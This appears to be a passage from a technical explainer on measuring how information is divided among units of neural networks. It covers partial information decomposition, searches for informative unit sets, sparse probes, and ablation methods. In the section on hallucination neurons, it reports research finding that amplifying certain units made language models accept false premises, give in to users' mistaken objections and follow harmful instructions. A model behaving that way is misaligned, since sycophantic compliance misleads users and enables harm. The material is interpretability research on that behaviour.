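The three quantities on the left are ordinary mutual informations, so there are three equations for four unknowns. For h₁ and h₂, the equations still determine all four atoms if none is negative. Both single-unit values are zero, so R, U₁ and U₂ must all be zero and S is 1 bit.

The two noisy copies, with 0.531 bits each and 0.742 together, are less clear-cut. If no atom is negative, R can be anything from 0.320 to 0.531 bits. At the lower end, each copy has 0.211 unique bits and there is no synergy. At the upper end, neither has any unique information and there are 0.211 bits of synergy. One could argue that each copy has unique information because they err on different images, so each corrects some of the other's mistakes. One could also argue that neither has any, because they are equally reliable and exchanging one for the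 other would gain nothing. The joint probabilities do not settle which description is right, so one has to add a definition.

With more units, the atoms also describe combinations of units. For three units, for example, one atom is the information available either from the first unit or from the second and third together. Matthias and colleagues explain that the number of atoms for n sources is the nth Dedekind number minus two (the Dedekind numbers are a rapidly growing sequence from combinatorics), while there are only 2ⁿ − 1 equations.

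| Units | Equations | Atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |

Williams and Beer note that a system of nine variables, which means eight sources and a target, has more than 5 × 10²² atoms.

The three-unit layer is one of the cases where PID works well. If all 18 atoms have to be non-negative, the equations alone determine them, and only two are above zero. The first is 0.531 bits, available either from h₃ or from h₁ and h₂ together. The second is 0.469 bits, available only from h₁ and h₂ together. This describes the layer better than any row of the earlier table. It also shows that no unit has a share of its own, because both atoms involve more than one unit. But the second network, which outputs h₃, has the same two atoms, so the decomposition doesn't show which units a network uses.

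### The dispute over redundancy

Researchers usually supply the missing definition by defining how much information a group of sources shares, but they have not agreed on how to do this. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 proposals and compare them on 20 properties people have wanted in such a measure. No proposal has all 20.

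Much of the disagreement goes back to a simple case. Let the label be a pair of independent fair bits, A and B, and let one unit record A and the other B. Each unit carries 1 bit, and together they carry 2. Most people would say that each unit has 1 unique bit and that nothing is redundant. Williams and Beer's original measure instead gives 1 bit of redundancy, and the equations then imply 1 bit of synergy. Critics objected that the measure compares how much information the units carry without taking into account whether it is the same information.

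A second layer can have the same three mutual informations as this one. One of its units records A and an unrelated random bit K, and the other records A and K xor B, so each has four activation levels. Each unit again carries 1 bit about the label (the value of A), and the two together carry 2 bits. The original measure's answer seems right for this second layer, since A is available from either unit and B only from both together. A rule that is popular because it is easy to compute sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-unit values, so it gives the same redundancy for both layers.

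Some researchers, however, count it as shared information when two independent units can rule out the same label. If A is 0, the label cannot be (1,1), and the same is true if B is 0. Calling the four labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 would also make it less obvious that the units record separate parts of anything. Liardi and colleagues trace many of the conflicts to whether a measure may depend on how the label is put together, or only on the probabilities.

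Better definitions will not remove all the conflicts. Matthias and colleagues prove that no PID can have all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information: non-negative values, a chain rule for a target with several parts, and invariance under relabelling. Their proof applies to the units h₁ = K and h₂ = K xor T when the target is the pair (K, T).

The units h₁ and h₂ share no information about K, because h₂ is independent of K. Once K is known, they also share no information about T, because h₁ is then a constant. By the chain rule, they therefore share no information about the pair (K, T).

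In the other order, T comes first. The units share no information about T, because h₁ is independent of it. Once T is known, each unit determines K, so they share a full bit about K, and the chain rule gives a total of 1 bit. This differs from the first result, although the two should agree because the target is the same.

*Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) gives a result for three or more sources. Take h₁, h₂ and a third unit equal to T, and let the target be all three values at once. Each unit carries 1 bit about the target, but the total is only 2 bits, since any two values determine the third. The separate amounts add up to 3 bits, so if the atoms are non-negative, some pair must share information. But every pair is independent, and the target is a relabelling of any pair. If independent units share no information about a copy of themselves, then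 no pair shares any, which is a contradiction.

According to Liardi and colleagues, only three of the 19 measures keep all atoms non-negative for three or more sources, and all three assign redundancy to the units that record A and B. Many of the others apply only to two sources or allow negative atoms, which are hard to interpret as amounts. Bohm and colleagues use the ordinary mutual information of whole sets instead of PID. They object that the original version of PID depends on a quantity called specific information, which is not additive.

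### The case for using it anyway

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that AI researchers should adopt PID despite these problems. Researchers often describe a capability as "emergent" or "synergistic" without saying what would count against the description. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Because redundancy has no universal definition, they recommend choosing one that suits the problem and checking the result with another definition.

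That check can matter a great deal. In one of Riedl and Rosas's examples, there are two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Each input alone carries 0.311 bits about the label, and the two together carry 0.811 bits. Riedl and Rosas define synergy as the most that someone could reveal about the label without revealing anything about either input alone. The best strategy is to reveal whether the inputs differ. If they differ, the label must be 0, and if they match, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so the synergy is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The rule that takes the smaller single-unit value as the redundancy gives 0.5 bits of synergy instead.

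A 2026 study by Pedro Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured synergy and redundancy in language models between attention heads or expert modules (sub-networks that process only some of the tokens), not between single units. The researchers recorded the size of each part's output at every token and decomposed the information that pairs of parts carry over time. Synergy was concentrated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. Networks with random weights did not show this pattern. Ablating the synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than ablating the redundant ones.

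The ablation result suggests that the synergy scores pick out something the models rely on. But the scores come from pairs, because Riedl and Rosas consider a full decomposition intractable for six or more sources. A pairwise search would find h₁ and h₂ in the three-unit layer, but it would find nothing if the label were the xor of three independent units, since no pair would carry any information about the label. The scores also use only the size of each head's output, which is one of many numbers the head computes.

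Riedl and Rosas note that PID does not determine whether the parts should be neurons, heads or layers, so a claim about synergy applies only to the parts the experimenter chose. In their guidelines, they add that decomposing recorded data does not justify a causal claim without an intervention such as ablation. PID can therefore suggest which combinations of units to test, but testing whether the network uses them requires another method.

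### Large sets of units

Dividing up the total is even less meaningful in large populations than in the small examples so far, because many separate groups of units can each hold nearly all of the information.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, estimated how information grows with the number of neurons in animal recordings. They divided the stimulus, or the animal's position, into 32 equally likely values, so no population could carry more than 5 bits. They took increasingly large random groups of neurons.

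| Recording | Neurons recorded | Neurons needed to halve the uncertainty | Neurons needed to come within 1% of 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex, striped patterns | 8,991 | 63 | 613 |
| Mouse visual cortex, natural images | 11,523 | 71 | 513 |
| Mouse hippocampus, position on a track | 1,485 | 174 | not reached |

The remaining uncertainty fell roughly exponentially. For the striped patterns, each added neuron removed about 1% of what was left, so every 70 or so neurons halved it. If that rate held from the start, the first neuron would add 0.05 bits and the 501st about 0.0003, although the 501st might be as informative as the first when used alone.

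If 613 neurons are enough, the 8,991 recorded ones could form 14 groups that share no neurons and each carry almost all the information about the stripes. Two people could then find different groups and both be right that theirs carries the information. Removing any single neuron from the full set would lose almost none of it.

These figures depend on the strong assumption that the neurons are conditionally independent, meaning that once the stimulus is known, one neuron's activity gives no information about another's. There are far too many possible joint responses to count, so Li and colleagues estimated how often each neuron is active for each stimulus and multiplied the probabilities. They then simulated responses from this model and averaged the logarithm of how many times more likely each response was under its own stimulus than overall.

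For the three-unit layer, the method would give 0.531 bits instead of 1. Given T, h₁ and h₂ are each still a fair coin, so the model counts them as noise even though together they determine T. The assumption can also make the estimate too high. Ten exact copies of h₃ carry 0.531 bits, but assuming that their errors are independent would give 0.997.

The model predicted the measured correlations between neurons well for the striped patterns and less well for natural images and the hippocampus. It failed to predict strong correlations in a fourth recording, from 53 cells in a salamander's retina. The assumption is harder to defend in an artificial network, because all the units respond to the same image and an unusual 4 may mislead many of them at once.

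Part of the finding holds without the assumption. By the chain rule, the neurons' contributions, taken in any order, add up to at most 5 bits, so no more than 500 neurons can add 0.01 bits or more each. Most of the 8,991 neurons must therefore add very little to those before them. The same argument applies to any large layer and a digit label, which has only 3.32 bits of information. The number of neurons needed to get close to the limit does depend on the assumption.

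### Do networks favour their own units?

One objection to the rotation example is that rotations are not all equivalent in real networks. Most hidden units apply a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, only to their own sum. If we rotate the activations of a ReLU layer, another ReLU layer usually could not have produced the result from the same inputs. The only linear remixings that such a layer can generally make by changing its weights are reordering its units and multiplying their activations by positive constants. Neither changes how much information each unit carries. On this view, the units are the natural coordinates, and moving information between them by rotation is only a mathematical trick.

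There is some evidence that the choice of units is not arbitrary. Amjad and colleagues found that, within individual layers of ReLU networks trained on small image datasets, ablating units that carried more information alone tended to reduce accuracy more. There would be little reason to expect this correlation if the choice were arbitrary. It did not hold when they ranked units from different layers together, partly because typical information values differ greatly between layers.

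Units can be better coordinates than arbitrary mixtures of them, as the objection says, but only where the nonlinearity has an effect. A ReLU unit that is above zero for every image passes on its sum unchanged, so a group of such units can be remixed like the Gaussian pair, as long as larger biases keep the new sums positive. There is also no nonlinearity of this kind in the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its results.

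The objection also addresses only the remixing argument. In the three-unit layer, h₁, h₂ and h₃ are individual units, and they are redundant and synergistic without any rotation. The nonlinearity inside a unit also does not determine whether the next layer gives that unit any weight. The correlation that Amjad and colleagues found is useful for choosing which units to test first, but a ranking by information can fail for a particular layer, as h₃ shows. Amjad and colleagues themselves give duplicated units and xor pairs as examples of what single-unit values miss.

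Another objection is that we could train networks so that their units share less information. If training penalises activity or allows only a few units to be active at a time, it becomes wasteful for several units to respond to the same thing, so each may come to represent something different. Riedl and Rosas report a related effect for expert modules. Synergy between the modules is higher when more of them process each token, which suggests that sparser routing reduces it.

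Information is not additive across units even in a perfectly sparse layer, although less sharing would make the layer easier to describe. Suppose the digit classifier had ten hidden units, each high for its own numeral and low for all others. Each unit alone carries 0.469 bits about the numeral, so the ten values add up to 4.69 bits, more than the 3.32 bits in the label. Yet leaving out any one unit loses no information, because if the other nine are all low, the numeral must be the missing unit's. The Shapley shares are 0.332 bits each, so the three measures still differ.

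The measures agree only when a unit adds the same amount of information whichever other units are already known, as with the two units that record A and B. Sparse training instead encourages units to be active on different images, so their information can overlap. When the unit for 4s is high, for example, we can infer that the image is not a 7, which we could also learn from the unit for 7s.

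## Searching for the units with information measures

Although there is generally no correct way to divide a layer's information among its units, an experimenter may still want a short list of units to study or ablate. Search methods produce this list from recorded activations. Some look for a small set of units that carries nearly all the information, while others start with the whole layer and discard units until information is lost. None of these methods changes the activations, so the units they select may not be the ones the network uses.

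### The smallest informative set

Bohm and colleagues define what they call a distinct informative set, using a threshold θ between 0 and 1. The set S has to carry at least that fraction of the task variable's entropy,

I(Y;S) ≥ θH(Y),

and no smaller set inside it may reach the same threshold. When θ is 1, the units in S together determine the task variable. The size of the smallest such set is the fragmentation of the information. A fragmentation of 1 means that some unit is sufficient by itself, and a fragmentation of 3 means that some set of three is sufficient but no pair is.

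The condition on smaller sets excludes sets with unneeded units. Adding units never lowers the information, so if two units in a 20-unit layer determine the label, so do all 262,144 sets that contain both.

The search checks single units, then all pairs, then all triples, and so on, stopping at the first size where some set reaches the threshold. It has to check every set only if none reaches the threshold. Measuring the whole layer first shows whether any set can reach it, since no subset carries more information than the whole layer.

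In the three-unit layer of the previous section, the network outputs h₁ xor h₂, which always equals the task variable T, and ignores h₃, a noisy copy of T. With θ = 1, no single unit is sufficient and the only sufficient pair is h₁ and h₂, so the search finds exactly the units that the network uses. With θ = 0.5, h₃ is sufficient by itself because it carries 0.531 bits, so the search stops before it reaches any pairs. The success with θ = 1 is partly luck, because the search would also select h₁ and h₂ for the other network in that section, which has the same activations but outputs h₃.

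Bohm and colleagues evolved artificial brains with one input, eight memory nodes and five outputs. The outputs had to repeat the input from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier, and 100 of 250 evolutionary runs produced a brain that did this perfectly. Eight memory nodes form only 255 non-empty sets, so it is easy to measure every set.

In the simplest perfect brain, a single memory node predicts each output, and the brain just passes bits from node to node. In the brain mentioned earlier, where two nodes jointly predict an output that neither predicts alone, the search finds nothing among the single nodes and then finds the pair, m₂ and m₇. Bohm and colleagues traced the pair's information back through the preceding steps. Let a and b be two successive bits in another memory node, m₆:

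| Step | m₆ | m₂ | m₇ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | | | |
| 2 | b | a | | |
| 3 | | b | a xor b | |
| 4 | | | | a |

Node m₂ copies m₆ with a delay of one step, and node m₇ takes the xor of the previous values of m₂ and m₆. If those previous values were a and b, m₂ now holds b and m₇ holds a xor b. The output is the xor of m₂ and m₇, which is b xor (a xor b) = a. This only delays a bit, but a ranking of single nodes by their information about the output would put both m₂ and m₇ last, with 0 bits each. In another perfect brain, the smallest sufficient set for one output has three members.

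Sometimes no sufficient set exists. In a second task, brains had to catch or avoid falling blocks depending on the blocks' size and direction. Some did this perfectly even though no set of memory nodes had complete information about many of the facts the task seems to require. Bohm and colleagues suggest that a brain might store information in its position relative to the block, or forget the block's size once it has chosen what to do. So an unsuccessful search does not show that the system never used the variable.

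There can also be several sufficient sets. In one of the block-catching brains, two sets of three nodes each predicted the next state of a memory node. The sets shared two nodes, but the third was an input in one set and a memory node in the other. The brain's wiring allowed for both, so it did not settle which set was responsible.

The search is manageable for the 20-unit digit classifier but becomes computationally difficult for larger layers. With binarised activations, it takes at least four units to determine a digit label, so the search can begin with the 4,845 sets of four. A layer of 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples.

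Searching many sets also makes errors in the estimates worse. Counting bias grows with the number of units, so larger sets seem more informative than they are. Among thousands of sets of the same size, the highest estimate is likely to be too high by chance. The experimenter should therefore choose the set using one part of the data and measure its information on another.

### Selecting units without labels

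*Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* proposes a search that uses no labels. It reduces each activation to its sign and counts how often each pattern of signs occurs in the layer. If we keep only some of the units, patterns that differ only in the discarded units become indistinguishable. The method divides the combined frequency of these patterns evenly among them and uses the KL divergence to measure how far the result is from the original frequencies. For a given number of units to keep, it selects the set with the smallest divergence, which is called the mapping entropy.

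If we keep h₁ and h₂ in the three-unit layer, each of their four joint patterns has a frequency of 0.25. Including h₃ splits this into 0.225 for images where h₃ is right and 0.025 for images where it is wrong, but the method divides it into 0.125 and 0.125. The mapping entropy is 0.9 × log₂(0.225/0.125) + 0.1 × log₂(0.025/0.125) = 0.531 bits. The other two pairs give the same value, because any two of the three units are independent and predict the third equally well. The method therefore does not favor the pair that determines T. Without labels, it would also select the same units whether the experimenter cares about the numeral or the slant of the handwriting.

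The paper tested the selection on a synthetic classification task and on MNIST images shifted to different positions. Networks reduced to the selected units outperformed networks reduced to random sets of the same size, most clearly when few units remained. This suggests that activation statistics carry some information about which units are useful. But random sets are easy to beat, since they often include several units that do nearly the same thing.

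### Relay information

Hintze and Adami include the network's answer in the calculation as well as the label. Their aim is to find the units through which information about the numeral reaches the output. Call the numeral "in" and the network's answer "out", and divide the hidden units into a retained set R and a set A of units set aside. The information that in, out and R all share is

I(in;out;R) = I(in;out) − I(in;out|R).

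This is the part of the relationship between numeral and answer that R accounts for. The relay information is the same quantity conditional on the units set aside:

I_R = I(in;out;R|A) = I(in;out|A) − I(in;out|R,A).

*Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Sardar, Khan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the information that passes through a set of units and not through the rest of the layer. Hintze and Adami added the condition on A because some units merely copy another unit's state and have no effect on the output, but still share information with both the numeral and the answer.

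The greedy search begins with every unit in R. It tries moving each unit to A in turn, computes the relay information of the units still in R, and permanently moves the unit whose removal reduces this information least. It then repeats this with the units left in R. For 20 units, this takes 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 evaluations, compared with 1,048,575 for all non-empty subsets. On a desktop computer, the greedy search took about 30 seconds and the full search about 24 hours.

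To count patterns, Hintze and Adami sort each unit's activations into two groups with k-means clustering, which places the boundary between high and low values where the activations separate best. They had previously used the median as the boundary, which puts half the images in each group. If a unit's activation is high only for images of 4s, the median would split the images of other numerals arbitrarily, while clustering would separate the 4s from the rest.

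Twenty binary units have more possible patterns than MNIST has images, which would normally make the estimates unreliable. Hintze and Adami argue that only a few patterns are common after training. They measured an entropy of about 3.32 bits for the hidden layer, the same as for ten equally frequent patterns. This argument may not hold for other networks. They conjecture that the greedy search could handle 1,000 units in 24 hours. But with that many units, nearly every image might have its own pattern, which would make the estimates meaningless.

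### A control network with known relays

Testing a search method requires a network in which the right answer is known. Hintze and Adami trained ten small networks, each with two hidden units, to recognise one numeral each, then combined them without further training into a single network with 20 hidden units. Only two hidden units connect to the output for 4s, for example, so any information that reaches this output has to pass through them. They compared this control with an ordinary network of 20 hidden units that learned all ten numerals together. For both networks, they measured relay information separately for each numeral, using only whether the image shows that numeral and the value of the corresponding output.

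Fewer than 0.9% of all subsets had more relay information than the greedy choice. This is a good result for 210 evaluations, although 0.9% of roughly a million subsets is more than 9,000. The greedy search can go wrong when several sets carry the same information. Hintze and Adami describe a case where three units relay the information together and two others duplicate it. Removing any one of the five loses no information, so the search has no basis for choosing, and its first choice determines whether it ends up with the pair or the three.

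They then scored the units in two ways. A unit's essentiality is the relay information lost when only that unit is removed from the set. Its importance is the sum of the losses in the greedy search up to and including its own removal. Summing matters in cases like a layer containing only h₁ and h₂. Removing the first unit loses the whole bit and removing the second loses nothing more, but the sum gives both units 1 bit. Because the sums overlap, the importance scores do not add up to the layer's total. They mostly reflect how late the search removed each unit.

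In the control network, both scores picked out the correct pair for each numeral, apart from some noise. In the ordinary network, the relays for different numerals overlapped heavily, and many units had high importance but low essentiality, because the information they carried about a numeral was also in the rest of the layer. Training method may affect this overlap. Sardar and colleagues applied the same measure to networks trained with dropout and found that units were involved in more numerals at once over a wide range of dropout rates.

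Hintze and Adami also ablated sets of units by setting their activations to zero. Larger sets tend to have more relay information, and ablating them tends to do more damage, so the analysis took set size into account. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variance in the damage for the control network and at least 45% for the ordinary one. The results for different sets are not independent, because the sets all come from the same 20 units and overlap heavily. Still, the results show that relay information is a useful guide to which sets are worth ablating.

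### Relay information in the three-unit layer

Hintze and Adami did not test their formula on a layer like the three-unit one, but the calculation is short. The three units together determine the output, so once all of them are known, the output has no further information to share with T. The term I(in;out|R,A) is therefore zero, and the formula reduces to

I_R = I(in;out|A).

Here the variable in is T, and out always equals T. With no units set aside, the relay information is 1 bit. Setting aside h₁ or h₂ alone leaves it at 1 bit, because each is independent of T. Setting aside h₃ alone leaves 0.469 bits, which is the uncertainty about T once h₃ is known.

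| Unit set aside | Relay information left (bits) | Loss (bits) | Loss of information in the remaining units (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.469 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.469 |
| h₃ | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0 |

By this measure, h₃ is the only unit whose removal causes a loss, although the network does not use it. Each unit's loss equals the information measured for that unit alone, as always happens when one unit is removed from the full set and the network makes no mistakes. Knowing h₃ is enough to predict most of what T and the output have in common, and conditioning on h₃ subtracts this as if it had passed through h₃ to the output.

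The greedy search would begin by discarding h₁ or h₂. If it discards h₁, then discarding h₃ as well would lose 0.531 bits, while discarding h₂ would lose the full bit, so it discards h₃ next and ranks h₂ as the most important unit. The network depends equally on h₁ and h₂, yet the search puts them at opposite ends of the ranking, and an arbitrary choice between ties decides which one ranks first. An exhaustive search would not help, because the two pairs that include h₃ each have 1 bit of relay information, while the pair that the network uses has only 0.469 bits.

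The last column of the table uses a different calculation, which Hintze and Adami give in an appendix to justify greedy removal. They measure the information that the remaining units carry about the output, without conditioning on the units set aside. In their example, two units are identical, so removing either one loses no information. In the three-unit layer, greedy removal with this measure would discard h₃ first and leave the correct pair.

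The two versions give different results even for an inert copy, the case that the condition on A was meant to handle. Suppose one unit carries T to the output and another is an exact copy that the network ignores. The appendix's reasoning implies that removing the copy loses no information, but the formula gives a loss of the whole bit because I(in;out|copy) is zero.

The paper does not make clear which version produced its results. The printed algorithm conditions only on units set aside in earlier rounds, so its first round agrees with the appendix. But it then discards the unit whose removal leaves the least information, while the text says the search discards the unit that contributes least. The published code may settle this.

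The three-unit calculation shows that the formula as written can favour a unit the network does not use, but not that this happened often in the MNIST networks, where ablation broadly supported the rankings. One result from the control network looks similar, because a unit had high importance for the numeral 1 although removing it lost nothing. If the units are numbered in the order of the ten small networks, this unit belongs to another numeral's network and has no connection to the output for 1.

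### Sparse probes

The methods so far rely on counting patterns, which is not practical for a language model with hundreds of thousands of units. For such models, researchers often train a sparse probe instead. This is usually a linear classifier that receives the activations of all the units but has to give most of them a weight of zero. Researchers then select the units with non-zero weights.

The standard way to do this is to add an L1 penalty to the probe's cross-entropy, so that training minimises

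cross-entropy + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

The penalty grows at the same rate λ however small a weight is. A weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero reduces the cross-entropy faster than λ. An L2 penalty uses squared weights, which grow very slowly near zero, so it makes weights small but rarely exactly zero.

L1 has a problem when units are correlated. Suppose two units always have the same activation and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. The L1 penalty is 2λ whether the weights are 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, so it doesn't favour one unit over the other. The L2 penalty is 4λ, 2λ and 4λ respectively, so it favours equal weights.

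Suppose that the second unit's activations are always 1% larger. A weight of 1.98 on the second unit then has the same effect as a weight of 2 on the first, so L1 selects the second unit and gives the first a weight of zero. L2 gives them weights of 0.99 and 1.00. In real data, which of two similar units has the slight advantage may depend on the training sample, so a new sample could make L1 switch entirely from one unit to the other. Zou and Hastie proposed combining the two penalties in 2005 so that correlated variables tend to be selected together.

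Sparse linear probes also miss synergy. In the three-unit layer, no weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ helps predict T, so the probe gives both a weight of zero and selects only h₃.

### Hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used a sparse probe to look for units associated with hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They sampled answers to trivia questions from six language models and labelled each answer as correct or hallucinated. For each unit in the models' feedforward layers, they measured the size of its contribution relative to its layer's total output while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to predict the label from these contributions.

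The probe selected fewer than one unit in a thousand, and in some models only about one in 100,000. For Gemma 3 4B, the selected units identified hallucinations on new trivia questions with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for a probe trained on the same number of random units. The selected units also did better on biomedical questions and on questions about things that do not exist. Across the six models and four sets of questions, they did better than random units in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about things that do not exist, where their accuracy was 43.1%, compared with 50.6% for random units.

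Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activations of the selected units associated with hallucination by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's mistaken objections and follow harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that the units reflect a general tendency to comply with the user.

A comparison with random units is weak evidence for localisation. It shows that the selected units are more informative than most, but many other sets might be just as informative. A better test would be to delete the selected units from the data, retrain the sparse probe and measure how much accuracy falls. If it hardly falls, other units also carry the information.

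### Five checks on the selection

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection and checked whether it was unique. They used Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a related medical model, each with 348,160 units in its feedforward layers. The questions came from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions people had asked on the web). They sampled ten answers per question and kept only the questions whose answers were all right or all wrong.

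The selected units predicted hallucinations. In Gemma, nine units reached an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA and eight reached 0.974 on BioASQ, where 0.5 is chance. On NQ-Open, four units reached only 0.628.

Cavus and colleagues then applied five diagnostics, which they propose as a minimum standard for claims of this kind:

- Correlation: how many selected units have a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with some unit that the probe did not select? More than about 30% is a warning sign.
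- Bootstrap stability: does the probe select the same units when it is trained on resampled data? The measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either, and a mean below 0.7 is a warning sign.
- Choice of penalty: how many of the units selected with L1 are among the same number of top-ranked units with L2? Less than half is a warning sign.
- Intervention: does changing the selected units have more effect than changing random units from the same layers?
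- Overlap between datasets and models: does the procedure select the same units for different questions or in a related model?

For Gemma, the first three gave these results:

| Dataset | Selected units correlated above 0.7 with an unselected one | Bootstrap overlap | L1 units also ranked highly by L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

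Of the 22 selected units, 19 had a highly correlated partner outside the selection. (The TriviaQA row comes from a repeat of the experiment, which selected ten units instead of nine.) At a correlation of 0.7, one unit linearly accounts for only about half of the other's variance, so the two are not interchangeable. Cavus and colleagues do not report how many randomly chosen units have such a partner. If nearly all of them do, the result is true of the whole model more than of the selected units in particular, but it would still give reason to doubt that any small selection is unique.

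The bootstrap result is more direct evidence because it shows that the selection changes between resamples. Two sets of ten units with an overlap of 0.47 share between six and seven units, so about a third of each set is different. However, Cavus and colleagues used only five resamples, which give ten pairs to compare. That is too few to say that BioASQ's 0.69 is really below the 0.7 threshold, and they describe the thresholds as empirical guidelines.

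We would expect L1 and L2 to disagree when units are correlated, but the disagreement does not show that the L1 units are unimportant. If ten similar units share a total weight of 2 under L2, each gets about 0.2. A less useful unit unlike the others could get a weight of 0.5 and rank above all ten.

The comparison between datasets gives the clearest sign that different units can serve the same function. The procedure selected four units for NQ-Open and eight for BioASQ, with none in common. Yet a probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ without further training. The information it uses on biomedical questions is therefore available outside the eight units selected for BioASQ.

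The selection is not completely arbitrary, though, because TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four selected units, while random sets of that size from 348,160 units would almost never share one. The probe selected one unit in layer 16 for both datasets in Gemma and again for BioASQ in MedGemma. These overlaps fit the idea that the probe repeatedly finds the same groups of correlated units but often picks different members. However, random sets may be too easy a comparison, because an L1 penalty can favour units whose contributions vary widely, regardless of the label.

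Cavus and colleagues set the nine TriviaQA units to zero and measured how often Gemma answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small but statistically significant drop. In MedGemma, zeroing seven units lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%, also a significant drop. They conclude that zeroing these units has a larger effect than zeroing random ones, but their significance tests compare zeroing only with leaving the model unchanged. On TriviaQA, zeroing random units from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, more than half as large a drop as zeroing the selected units caused. The remaining difference is one percentage point, and they report no test of it.

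It is also not obvious why suppressing hallucination neurons should make answers less accurate. One possible reason is that the scoring rule counts refusals as wrong answers, so a model that became more cautious could score lower. Or the intervention may have made the model slightly worse at everything, a possibility Cavus and colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

They propose, but have not yet run, a stronger control that draws the comparison units from those highly correlated with the selected ones. If changing these correlated units had the same effect as changing the selected units, the probe would have found members of a larger group that affects the model's answers. If only changing the selected units had the effect, the case for localisation would be much stronger.

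## Ablating units

Ablation can show whether the network uses the units that a search selected. The experimenter replaces those units' activations and measures how much worse the network performs. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to Newell, who suggested removing components from complex engineered systems to learn what each one contributed.

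### The procedure

The experimenter first chooses the units, using data that the ablation test will not use. The next choice is the replacement value. The common options are:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a dataset.
- Resample ablation uses the unit's activation on another input, chosen at random.
- Counterfactual ablation uses the unit's activation on a similar input that has a different correct answer.

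Counterfactual ablation is a form of activation patching, because the replacement depends on the current input. One can also replace only part of an attention head's computation. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) ablates a head by making each token draw equally on itself and all earlier tokens, so the head still passes information along but can no longer select which tokens the information comes from.

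The performance measure needs as much care. Hütten and colleagues zeroed random weights in DETR, a network that locates and labels objects in photographs. Zeroing half the weights that feed one type of attention layer lowered the score for locating objects by 26 points, but the labelling score stayed stable up to that level. Zeroing 30% of these weights in a single block raised the labelling score by up to 1.3 points. But they computed that score only for objects the network had located, so it might also rise if the damaged network missed the hardest ones.

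An average over all classes can hide a large effect on one of them. In an experiment by Bau and colleagues, described by Amjad and colleagues, ablating four of the 512 channels in one layer of a scene-recognition network reduced the network's rate of detecting ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%.

Finally, the experimenter needs controls, because removing almost any large set of units does some damage. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, give an example of how much the size of the set matters. They used 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) and ranked the units in the models' feedforward layers by their estimated effect on each task. They then ablated the top units for one task and tested the model on the others. In Qwen2.5-32B, the average losses of accuracy, in percentage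 points, were:

| Units ablated | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Ablating 5% of the units chosen for the wrong domain did nearly as much damage as ablating 0.1% chosen for the right one, so only sets of the same size can be compared fairly.

The usual control is to ablate many random sets of the same size from the same layers. If the chosen set were no different from a random one, ablating it would have a 1 in 100 chance of doing more damage than all 99 random sets, or a 1 in 6 chance with only five random sets. Random sets can also be too weak a comparison when many units are inactive. In one layer of 250 units, Amjad and colleagues found only about 70 active ones, so a random set of ten would include about three active units. Ablating any ten active units would probably do more damage, whatever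 information they carried.

### The replacement value can decide the result

Suppose that a label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that two units are exact copies of it. The output is 1 when the sum of the two activations is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The network is right on every input. This table gives its accuracy after ablation:

| Replacement value | One copy replaced | Both copies replaced |
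|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Mean (0.5) | 100% | 50% |
| Value from a random input | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Value from an input with the opposite label | 50% | 0% |

If we replace one copy with 0, the sum equals the remaining copy and the output is still correct. If we replace it with 0.5, the sum is 0.5 or 1.5 and the output is also correct. If we replace it with its value on a random input, that value is 0 half the time, and the output is still correct. The other half of the time it is 1, so the output is always 1, which is correct for half of those inputs. The accuracy is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%.

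The remaining copy still determines the label in every case, so the lower accuracies come from how the output unit combines a correct activation with a wrong one, not from a loss of information about the label.

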